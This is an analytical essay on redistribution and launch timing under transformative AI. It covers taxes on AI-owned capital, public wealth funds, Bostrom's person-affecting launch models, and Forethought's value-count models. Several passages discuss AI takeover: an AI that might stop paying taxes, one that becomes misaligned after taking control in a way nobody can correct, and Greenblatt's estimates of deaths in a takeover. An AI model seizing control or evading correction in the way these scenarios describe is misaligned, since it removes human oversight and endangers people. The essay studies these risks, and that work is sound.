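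Krier, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, warns that long-range predictions rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result. He says he rarely finds such predictions enough to justify decisive action now. The same caution applies to confident forecasts that property will disappear.

### How governments could raise the money

A progressive tax on capital takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. An annual tax of 1 per cent on the largest fortunes cancels out a one-point advantage in annual growth, so it acts directly on the process that concentrates wealth. Its main weakness is that capital can move abroad. If one country takes 2 per cent a year and another takes nothing, a fortune that moves from the first to the second will be about seven times as large after a century as an identical one that stays.

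Mowshowitz's rule of thumb is that most rich people accept high income taxes but leave when a government taxes their wealth. He gives no figures for this. He thinks the largest powers could enforce a global wealth tax if they wanted to, because they can restrict capital movements and pressure smaller countries. A tax on distant galaxies would be harder to enforce, because neither messages nor enforcers can travel faster than light.

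**Consumption taxes.** Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend relying on consumption taxes while labour is losing value but humans still do most of the consuming. Taxing the ordinary return on capital discourages saving, but taxing spending at a constant rate does not, because people gain no tax advantage by spending sooner. They show that such a tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. For instance, a 25 per cent tax on purchases has the same effect as taking 20 per cent of both.

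A government could try to impose the one-off tax directly. In theory this is better than taxing returns every year, since people can't avoid a surprise tax on what they already own. But a government that has done it once might do it again, and investors who expect that will invest less.

A consumption tax is much less useful for changing who has control. An owner who reinvests everything pays no tax and keeps all the voting rights attached to their shares, while their fortune still grows. This should concern anyone worried about lasting power, though it may not bother someone worried mainly about poverty.

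Land can't be moved abroad, and taxing its unimproved value doesn't reduce its supply. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing radio frequencies and satellite orbits in a similar way. Such taxes would raise little at first, because natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income, and Trammell and Patel think that share may take a long time to rise substantially.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* is more sceptical of "token taxes", which charge for the text and other output that AI models produce. In its model, software can run on any suitable machine and becomes abundant, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers and robots. A token tax might reduce inequality for a while, but the income it taxes shrinks towards zero. The paper also considers a proposal to sell permits for building computers and robots. Owners would find the permit charge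 harder to evade because they would have to pay it before the machines were built.

### Taxing AI systems as a harvest

Consumption taxes stop working if AI systems own most capital and spend it on their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood treat this case as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much fruit and timber to take from a growing forest. If people take too much now, less will grow later.

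In their model an AI entity owns all capital K and produces AK each year, where A includes the capital left over after wear. The entity spends a fraction 1 − γ of this on its own goals, and the government takes a fraction τ of the remainder for people. Human consumption and next year's capital are then

consumption = τγAK

next year's capital = (1 − τ)γAK

People value consumption logarithmically, so each doubling adds the same amount of well-being, and they multiply the value of well-being by β for every year they have to wait for it. A higher τ raises consumption in every year by the same proportion, but it also slows growth, and this loss compounds. With a constant tax rate, the part of people's lifetime well-being that depends on τ is

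ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives τ = 1 − β. If β is 0.96, a common estimate, the best tax is 4 per cent a year. This rate doesn't depend on the AI's productivity or goals.

For example, suppose capital would grow by 20 per cent a year without the tax. A 4 per cent tax reduces growth to about 15 per cent, and a 10 per cent tax reduces it to 8 per cent. The higher rate brings in two and a half times as much in the first year, but after about 14 years the lower rate brings in more each year.

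The 4 per cent figure depends on assumptions about people's preferences. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that it rises to about 11 per cent if people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later. The figure also depends on how impatient people are. A society that gave future well-being almost the same weight as present well-being would set β close to 1 and take almost nothing, leaving nearly all the capital with the AI in the hope of taking more later.

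Such patience would be dangerous if the AI might one day stop paying. The model assumes that the AI always pays, although it owns all the capital and the humans own none. A real government would need some way to enforce the tax, and might sensibly take more while it still could. Suppose the government expects a 5 per cent chance each year that payments will end for good. On the same logarithmic assumptions, it should discount later payments as if β were 0.96 × 0.95, or about 0.91, which raises the best tax to about 9 per cent.

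### What people would receive

Governments also have to decide what to do with the money. Trammell and Ho order the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital, and leave out the question of how governments would raise the revenue. The table follows their order and adds a weakness for each proposal.

| Proposal | Citizens' control over capital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
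| Philanthropy | None; owners choose to give | Owners can stop |
| Universal basic income, an equal cash payment | Votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms | A later government can cut it or let it lag behind growth |
| Sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund | The state votes as a shareholder | Whoever controls the state controls the fund |
| Universal basic capital, shares in each person's name | People vote and collect dividends themselves | People may sell, and small shareholders find it hard to act together |
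| Universal basic capital with kill switches | People can also shut down particular machines | Accidents, theft and sabotage |

Redistributing capital is harder to reverse than redistributing income. Suppose capital earns all income and the poorer half of the population owns 1 per cent of it, which is the share of publicly traded stock that the poorer half of American households own now. A 30 per cent tax on capital income, paid out equally, would raise the poorer half's share of income to 15.7 per cent. Dividing 30 per cent of the capital equally among everyone would have the same effect on income. If a later government repealed the tax, the poorer half's share would fall back to 1 per cent. To undo the transfer of capital, the government would have to confiscate shares from the entire population.

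*Redistributive Policies* also finds in its model that broad capital ownership reduces inequality in both wealth and income, while a capital tax that pays for a basic income affects only income inequality. Capital payments also grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a basic income needs a rule that links it to growth, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby against that rule. The paper adds that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again. It assumes that humans keep control of AI.

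Trammell and Ho ask why a government should not just give people cash and let them buy shares if they want. They mention three possible reasons: people might save too little, widespread ownership might protect everyone from domination by a few, and large funds may have access to better investments. Because protection from domination is a shared benefit, someone who sells their shares gets all the money but bears only a tiny part of the increased risk to society, so people left to themselves would probably hold too few.

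Kill switches are an extreme example of direct control. If robots did all the work, people could switch some of them off, much as workers now strike. The threat would work only if enough people acted together and the owners could not quickly replace or repair the machines.

Companies could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, which is called a windfall clause. OpenAI once capped some investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit. If an investment had grown ten-thousandfold, the non-profit would have received 99 per cent of its value. Before the company's 2025 restructuring, Alexander described its plan to drop the cap. A voluntary promise is of little use if the company can change it before the profits arrive.

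### A fund that owns a tenth of everything

Suppose the world's wealth is 500 trillion dollars and all eight billion people have equal claims on a fund that holds 10 per cent of it. The fund is worth 50 trillion dollars, or 6,250 dollars per person. If it pays out 3 per cent a year, each person gets about 188 dollars a year. If total wealth then grows a thousandfold at today's prices and the fund grows just as fast, each claim is worth 6.25 million dollars and pays about 188,000 dollars a year.

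This would end poverty in the ordinary sense, although things in fixed supply, such as seaside land, might become far more expensive. It would barely affect inequality at the top. If a thousand people owned the remaining 90 per cent equally, each would start with 450 billion dollars and end with 450 trillion. Each would have 72 million times as much as an ordinary person both at the start and at the end, and together they could outvote everyone else by nine to one.

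The fund would keep its 10 per cent only if it grew as fast as other fortunes. Suppose the other owners reinvest everything and their fortunes grow by 30 per cent a year, while the fund's payments reduce its growth to 27 per cent. After about 26 years, the other fortunes have grown a thousandfold, each claim is worth about 3.4 million dollars, and the fund's share has fallen below 6 per cent. After another 26 years, its share is about 3 per cent. Governments could prevent this by adding new capital to the fund every year or by taxing the other owners.

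Creating the fund would be hard as well. Companies could issue one new share to it for every nine that already exist, but this would not give it a tenth of houses, farmland or government-owned assets. Population growth would dilute the claims unless the rules limited who received one. No world government exists to set up the fund. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without advanced AI of their own could permanently lose the leverage to compete in global markets and politics. These countries would also find it hard to demand a place in a fund run by countries with advanced AI. An American fund that paid only Americans would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity.

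### What has to happen before the transition

A measure can wait if the people who would want it later will still have the power to introduce it. Korinek and Lockwood's timetable puts public funds, windfall clauses and universal basic capital before the loss of labour income, consumption taxes during it, and taxes on AI-owned capital last. They order the taxes mainly by how efficiently each would raise money at each stage. If human leverage declines along the way, some preparations for the last stage have to come first. The rate of a tax on AI systems can be set later, but the legal right to inspect their accounts and the practical ability to stop a system that refuses to pay must be in place before those systems own nearly everything.

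The most urgent measures concern who controls the machines that enforce the law. A later tax will not work if automated police and armies obey the people who would have to pay it. Rules on whether AI systems can own property and who may claim resources in space should also be set before large owners have an interest in blocking them.

International agreements are easier to reach while more countries have something to offer. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which a lead in AI reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up through policy or competition. Countries that had fallen behind would then have little to bargain with.

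The arguments for and against public stakes in companies are more evenly balanced. Korinek and Lockwood point out that shares bought early act as insurance, because they pay most if AI transforms the economy and wages collapse. But nobody knows which companies will earn the profits, so a broad fund is safer than a bet on today's AI developers. A large state fund could also give a government dangerous influence over those developers.

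Governments can mostly wait to decide the size of a basic income, the balance between different taxes and how to tax land on Earth. They will know more about wages and prices later, and the land will still be there to tax. Waiting also avoids some harms. Mowshowitz, for example, supports redistribution in a world without wages, but thinks a wealth tax in California now would drive out the companies it was meant to tax.

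Whether to wait for a larger transfer of ownership depends on how likely voters are to keep their power. Suppose a 10 per cent public stake created now has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the transition, while a government that waits might be able to create a 30 per cent stake. The early stake is worth 8 per cent in expectation, so waiting is better only if the chance of the later transfer is above about 27 per cent. Alexander's view that government action is "pretty likely" would favour waiting, while L Rudolf L's argument that people will lose their leverage favours acting now.

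## Calculations that count surviving people

A public fund helps only people who live long enough to receive its payments. The speed at which advanced AI arrives partly determines how many people alive today will live that long. Developing it more slowly could make it safer, but people would keep dying of diseases it might have cured.

In 2003 Bostrom argued that someone who holds the total view should put safety ahead of speed, even though delay looks like an enormous loss on that view. If a future civilisation could support ten billion people around each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But stars last for billions of years, and our choices could probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the available resources last a billion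 years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of them, the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, and his Maxipok rule is based on this reasoning.

The answer is less clear on the person-affecting view. Extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of 40 years of life from about six billion people. Bostrom compared this loss to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If technology could soon let living people survive for centuries or longer, extinction would take far more from them, but so would dying of old age just before the technology arrived. People who hold this view therefore have to balance the two dangers.

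### Launching now or never

Bostrom's 2026 paper works out that balance for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will kill the patient if left untreated.

Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and L1 the number they would have if it worked. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

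(1 − x) × L1 > L0, or x < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (just over 30). For L1 he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

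This figure depends almost entirely on the extra centuries. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, L1 would be 60 and the limit 33 per cent. Better lives also raise the limit: if a year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year before it, L1 counts double, and the two limits rise to 98.6 and 67 per cent.

The rule compares launching now with never launching, so someone who accepts a 90 per cent risk under it might still do much better by waiting ten years for a safer system.

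### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of eight billion. If we count only how many living people survive, a year's delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. A one-point cut would justify a delay of about 15 months, compared with more than ten million years on the total view.

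The calculation assumes that an earlier launch would have saved all 62 million people, which requires the launch to succeed and the cures to reach everyone. If the launch had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected number saved would fall by a fifth, and the break-even point would fall to 0.6 points. If half the world also never received the cures, the break-even point would halve to 0.3 points. A lag of several years between the launch and the cures would matter less, because delaying the launch by a year would still delay the cures by a year, and a similar number of people would miss them.

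### The best time to launch

In Bostrom's first timing model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a constant fraction each year. If the risk starts at p0, it is p0e^(−rt) after t years, where r measures how fast research makes progress. People face a yearly risk of death m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Their expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))/m1

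The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which to launch:

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting costs more life than it saves. The table applies the formula to several cases.

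| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research makes progress very quickly, because the danger soon passes. Unless the initial risk is extreme, they are also short when progress is very slow, because waiting then adds little safety. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress.

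The risk at launch can still be very high. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, people launch when there is a 32 per cent chance that everyone will die. They do so because they expect 774 years of life on average, and waiting longer would reduce that average.

The model probably overstates the harm of delay. A constant yearly risk of 1 in 40 implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so most of their deaths will come decades from now. At the real death rate of 0.8 per cent, a calculation that counts only survivors gives an optimal wait of about 19 years instead of nine when the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The risk at launch is then 7 per cent instead of 19 per cent. The true optimal wait would be somewhat shorter, because death rates among today's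 population will rise as it ages.

### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds a pure time preference, which means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, a life that would last 40 years on average is worth 18.2 discounted years, and one that would last 1,400 years is worth only 32.6. Because the later centuries hardly count, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

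Discounting also lengthens the best wait. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. The general finding that waits are modest therefore depends on the pace of safety research.

Better lives after the launch shorten the wait. If they are twice as good as life now, it falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Even if they were infinitely better, people would still wait 3.6 years to have the best chance of living to enjoy them. Without discounting, that last wait would be 9.1 years. Discounting shortens it because impatient people dislike postponing something wonderful, so discounting can favour either speed or delay.

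All these calculations treat 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He represents this with a utility function in which extra years matter less the more a person already has. Using a parameter from health economics, he values L years at L^0.74, which lowers the 97 per cent limit to 93 per cent.

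That is still a bold attitude to risk. Someone with this utility function would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death for a 60 per cent chance of doubling their remaining years. With a more sharply curved function, L^0.2, the highest acceptable risk of death for extending 40 remaining years to 1,400 would be 51 per cent. Nobody has faced such a choice, so evidence from ordinary medical decisions is a weak guide to which curve is right.

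### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom divides the future into the period before AGI is ready to deploy and a possible pause afterwards. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He then expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that.

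Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready, and three months of work halve it. About 15 million people die in those months, but the lower risk saves 800 million in expectation. Later, when the risk is 5 per cent and falls each year by a twentieth of its current level, another year of work saves about 20 million people in expectation while 62 million die, so the pause should have ended by then. In Bostrom's own scenarios, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. It can also be worth shortening the period before the system is ready, to reach the rapid safety gains sooner.

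A fixed date is also worse than a plan that responds to evidence. In another version of the model, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. A system with risk x fails each safety test with probability x. The average risk starts at 50 per cent. Ignoring the safety work between tests, one pass would lower it to about 20 per cent and one failure would raise it to about 80 per cent. A developer who responds to the results can launch early after several passes and keep working after failures. Such tests do not reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, although the difference is 800 million lives on the survivor count.

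Changes in ordinary death rates would also affect the pause. Early AI might spread biological weapons or help to start a war, which would make waiting more dangerous. An effective treatment for ageing would make waiting much safer. Bostrom describes a case in which people expect age-related decline to slow by 90 per cent within five years. Pausing for 50 years of safety research would then lead to less loss of life than pausing for ten years would now.

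He advises developing AGI quickly, then being ready to slow down before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the models alone don't support any particular policy. A government pause might come too early, drive research into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when it resumes. The pause might also never end if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

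Bostrom favours a pause in which the leading developer stops for as long as its lead over competitors lasts, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. Moving fast before AGI could also intensify the race, which would make stopping hardest when a pause was most valuable.

### Priority to the worse off

Old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch because they are least able to wait for a safer one. Poor people may also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, favours launching sooner.

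The argument depends on who counts as worse off. The old get priority if it is people with few years left, and the young do if it is people who have lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom rejects the second answer with the case of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment. The only dose available would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it, since both would otherwise have lives of the same length. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans.

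Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. This view would favour a later launch, because children would risk losing a normal life while the old had already had theirs. He replies that years after 70 seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

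He measures how badly off people would be without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead look at how their lives turn out. A five-year-old whom AI kills at launch has one of the shortest lives, so this version gives much more weight to preventing a catastrophe. So prioritarianism favours speed only if people are ranked by their prospects before launch.

### Valuing consumption instead of years

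A calculation based on income can lead to much greater caution. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth. Consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year if humans stay in charge, and by 5 to 40 per cent if a well-aligned AI takes over. A misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. The value of consuming an amount C is

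u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where θ measures aversion to risk and extinction has a value of zero. When θ is 1, the function becomes the logarithm of C, so each doubling of consumption is equally valuable. The planner then accepts a risk of between 5.5 and 91 per cent, depending on the growth rate and how much the future counts. When θ is 2, the planner never accepts more than about 1 in 75,000.

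The gap is so large because the value of consumption can never exceed 1 when θ is 2, and people are already so close to that ceiling that further growth would add almost nothing. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. If it were only ten times the minimum, the planner with θ at 2 would accept a risk of about 6 per cent, assuming 40 per cent growth and a 5 per cent discount rate. The near-total refusal to take risks therefore comes from the choice of minimum as well as from risk aversion.

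The planner also gains only extra consumption, whereas the people in Bostrom's calculation gain extra years of life. Bostrom cites work by the economist Charles Jones, who found that people should accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. People who already have enough to eat may value another decade with their families far more than a tenth car.

Growiec and Prettner add a danger that Bostrom's models leave out. An AI could start with good goals, take control, and later become misaligned in a way that nobody can correct. If the chance of misalignment at the start is 20 per cent, and an AI that starts well has a 20 per cent chance of becoming misaligned later, the total chance of catastrophe after a takeover is 20 + 0.8 × 20, or 36 per cent. Tests before launch might not detect the risk of later misalignment at all. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little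 in AI safety, even under the assumptions that make their planner most willing to take risks.

### A takeover that leaves survivors

A misaligned AI that took over might leave some people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose notes on the subject Bostrom cites, guesses that a takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people alive at the time, with about a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. He calls the topic very speculative.

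Greenblatt considers three ways people might die. The AI might kill them to make its takeover easier, destroy their environment while building factories and power stations, or kill them because it wants them dead. He thinks an AI would need only a very weak reason to spare people from its industrial expansion, because moving them into shelters might delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AI less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It might have such a reason if it cared slightly about people, or expected other powerful beings to reward it for keeping them alive.

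One critic replied that a billionth of those resources could still be an entire galaxy. An AI that liked humans a little but liked something else much more would use the galaxy for that instead, just as someone who prefers peaches to apples might never buy an apple. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however large that amount is. People sometimes show this kind of concern for others, but that is weak evidence that an AI with very different origins would.

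If Greenblatt is right, a 20 per cent risk of takeover means 800 million expected deaths, instead of the 1.6 billion expected if a takeover kills everyone. A year's delay would then have to cut the risk of takeover by about 1.6 percentage points to break even, twice as much as if everyone died. Counting survivors makes speed look better, even though Greenblatt expects a takeover to leave people without power and make the future much worse.

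Bostrom suggests that even a 100 per cent risk of launching a misaligned superintelligence might be tolerable, since some people could survive. But this requires the survivors to live much longer than they otherwise would. If half of humanity dies in a takeover, the rest must live more than 80 further years on average for overall life expectancy to exceed 40 years. A misaligned AI might spare people without curing their diseases. If the survivors get only the usual 40 years, the highest tolerable risk is 98.6 per cent, compared with 97.1 per cent if nobody survives.

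### A chance that all die and the certain death of most

A plan with a 97 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected 240 million survivors, and so does a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that his measure of risk could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so his first rule gives both plans the same score.

One reader used this to attack the rule, arguing that if it is monstrous to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, the gamble is monstrous too. Most people would be horrified by a plan for such certain killing, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave nobody, while the 240 million survivors of the killing could rebuild civilisation.

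Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to continue is not. A lottery would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

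His first reply is fair, but the reader's comparison also applies to his more complicated timing models. In the example above, people launch at a 32 per cent risk of extinction, which has the same expected number of deaths as a launch certain to kill 32 per cent of them. The distinction between killing and allowing also matters less if the deaths in both cases are a side effect of the same launch. The point about equality is stronger. But if the unequal outcome is worse because 240 million people survive when others don't, it would, oddly, be better in one respect if they died too.

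A small concern for future generations can greatly change the best time to launch. If people in the same example would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to 16 per cent. Many grandparents would probably make that sacrifice, but a calculation that leaves out future people can't fully account for it.

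### Whether people would agree to the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom concentrates on people alive today and says nothing about their consent. He thinks most people would be appalled to be asked what risk of human extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they wouldn't agree to 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. They also care about things other than their own well-being, including what happens after they die.

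Haggstrom admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery supports him, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. A developer who launches superintelligence acts on eight billion people at once, including those who would rather keep their ordinary lives.

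Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse in advance. Bostrom can say that the results come from the person-affecting view and are not his recommendations, but politicians and AI companies may still read them as support for going faster. The paper somewhat shocked Haggstrom, who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

In reply to readers with similar complaints, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethical view, and that it is useful to study one part at a time. He also argued that governments already focus more narrowly than his models do, since they spend little on foreigners and very little on the far future. One reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

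Studying one ethical view at a time is reasonable, and Bostrom states the restriction in his title and introduction. But his result depends so heavily on leaving out future people and consent that it should carry little weight in a decision that involves both. It is most useful as a reminder that people also die during a delay.

### Whether numbers should count at all

In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek questioned whether the number of lives matters even in simple cases. Suppose a doctor has enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Most of us would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin, to give each of the six an equal chance. He reasoned that if the five die, each loses one life and nobody loses five, so he asked for whom their deaths would be worse than the death of the one.

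One answer begins with a case where one person is on each side and a coin flip is fair. If a second person joins one side and the doctor still flips the coin, the newcomer can complain that the doctor decided as if she weren't there. The number of lives should at least break the tie. Taurek could reply that the newcomer does count, because she gets the same chance as everyone else.

Another answer is to consider the choice before anyone knows who will be in which group. A policy of saving the five gives each of the six people a five-in-six chance of living, while a coin flip gives each of them a one-in-two chance. Everyone therefore has a reason to prefer the policy of saving the five, and the argument doesn't require adding up losses across different people.

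This second answer supports counting lives when people face much the same danger, as they would from an AI that might kill everyone, but it gives less support to trading the lives of one known group for those of another. An 85-year-old knows that she will probably die before a ten-year delay ends, and a child knows that he will probably outlive it. When people know this, it is much harder to find a policy that improves everyone's prospects, so the 62 million deaths a year can't simply be weighed against a risk to the young as if each person were equally likely to be in either group.

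Taurek's challenge matters less for the choice between launching now and never launching. On Bostrom's figures, even a child who could expect another 70 years would gain life expectancy from launching now, as long as the risk was below 95 per cent. If only length of life mattered, launching now at a lower risk than that would be a better bet for almost every individual than never launching.

### Counting people who can be copied

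All of these calculations assume that it is clear who counts as one person. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considers a future in which that assumption fails. In this future, scientists learn to run scanned human brains on computers before anyone can write equally intelligent software from scratch. Hanson calls these minds uploads, and people can copy them like any other program.

Hanson gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to repay a loan for its computer and still have a life worth living. The copy is already a trained lawyer, so it can start work at once. She agrees to more copies as long as they would still earn enough. Wages for contract lawyers fall towards the lowest amount she would accept, and many other lawyers lose their jobs. The total number of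 contract lawyers rises, but a large fraction of them are copies of her.

The same thing could happen in other professions. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a new person is expensive compared with copying an existing upload, or if computers are cheap enough for the first uploads to run very fast and gain experience early. Copying would favour people who are capable, willing to work for little, and keen to stay alive even when life is hard.

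A simple head count would then be a poor measure of how many people had survived. Suppose a disaster kills a billion of today's eight billion people, and the lawyer makes a billion copies of herself. There are still eight billion minds, but a billion people have died and the billion new minds are all copies of one person. Someone could also maximise the head count by copying whoever was cheapest to run.

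One way to avoid this is to count a person as a survivor if at least one copy of them still exists. The lawyer then counts once, however many copies she has, and the head count falls to seven billion. But if someone later deletes all her copies except one, under this rule nobody has died. That may be right if the deleted copies were an hour old, but it seems wrong if each had spent 30 years with its own friends, work and memories.

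Hanson expects many uploads to see deletion differently. If a copy runs out of money and loses its computer, an upload might think of this as losing the memories since the last copy, much like forgetting a party after drinking too much. He expects this attitude to spread because uploads who hold it will take more risks and make more copies. Selection would then favour the attitude whether or not it was correct, so the uploads' opinion would be doubtful evidence about whether deletion is death.

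Stored copies are also hard to count. A backup that nobody ever runs has no experiences, so it would be strange to count the person as a survivor. But if someone runs a backup after a thousand years, the person may have survived. An expected count would have to include the chance of this happening, and whoever does the calculation would have to decide how long a gap a person can survive.

The survivor count already leaves out who owns the machines, and once people can be copied, it also no longer gives even a rough idea of how many different people have a say. Hanson points out that the rule of one vote per person would need substantial changes. If each copy had a vote, the lawyer could win elections by paying for more copies. If all her copies shared one vote, a billion minds with separate lives would have no more say than one unscanned human.

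## Models that count surviving values

Once people can copy themselves, a head count is a poor guide to how many different outlooks have power. The value count measures this directly. Someone might want a high count out of fairness to the people who hold those outlooks. If a thousand people decide how to use the resources of space, everyone else loses their say, even if the thousand decide well. Forethought adds that many ways of concentrating power, such as coups, are illegitimate and tend to put the wrong people in charge.

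A high count also protects against moral error. Nobody knows which moral outlook is right, and a world that gives everything to one outlook could lose nearly everything if that outlook is wrong. Different outlooks can also gain from moral trade. Forethought uses its models to estimate the value of these benefits and others, but not of fairness.

### The chance that someone has the right values

In the model, each powerholder has a probability p of having the right values and using most of their resources to act on them. Forethought calls such a person a bodhisattva, a Buddhist term for someone who works for the good of all beings. The right values are those the model's author would endorse on reflection, roughly ones that favor a universe full of diverse, flourishing beings. Readers can substitute their own ideal without changing the arithmetic.

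One powerholder fails to be a bodhisattva with probability 1 − p. If the powerholders' values are independent of each other, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is a bodhisattva is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.1 per cent for 10 powerholders, 9.5 per cent for the thousand owners in Few Owners, and 63 per cent for 10,000 powerholders. When there are few powerholders, doubling their number nearly doubles the chance.

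A single bodhisattva could matter a great deal because most people, whom Forethought calls easygoers, want things that a small part of the universe can supply. They might want a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about what happens beyond it. If the world auctions off space, easygoers bid up the price of nearby resources while distant galaxies stay cheap, so a bodhisattva can buy an enormous region for a modest sum.

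The value of p is mostly guesswork. Forethought estimates that between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these guesses gives a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 4.

### Competition from rivals

Bodhisattvas might have to compete for the distant galaxies with rivals, who want as many resources as they can get for uses that produce almost nothing a bodhisattva values. Rivals might want to keep space untouched, or to fill it with copies of themselves. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, and both groups have the same average resources, Forethought sets the value of the future at B/(R + B) of the maximum.

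Let q be the probability that a powerholder is a rival. Anyone who bids for distant space is then a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), which is also the bodhisattvas' expected share if there is at least one bidder. The probability of at least one bidder is 1 − (1 − p − q)^n. The expected value of the future, as a fraction of the maximum, is the product:

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^n]

The table sets p at 1 in 10,000 and varies the number of rivals.

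| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Expected value if 1 in 10,000 are rivals | If 1 in 1,000 are rivals | If 1 in 10 are rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

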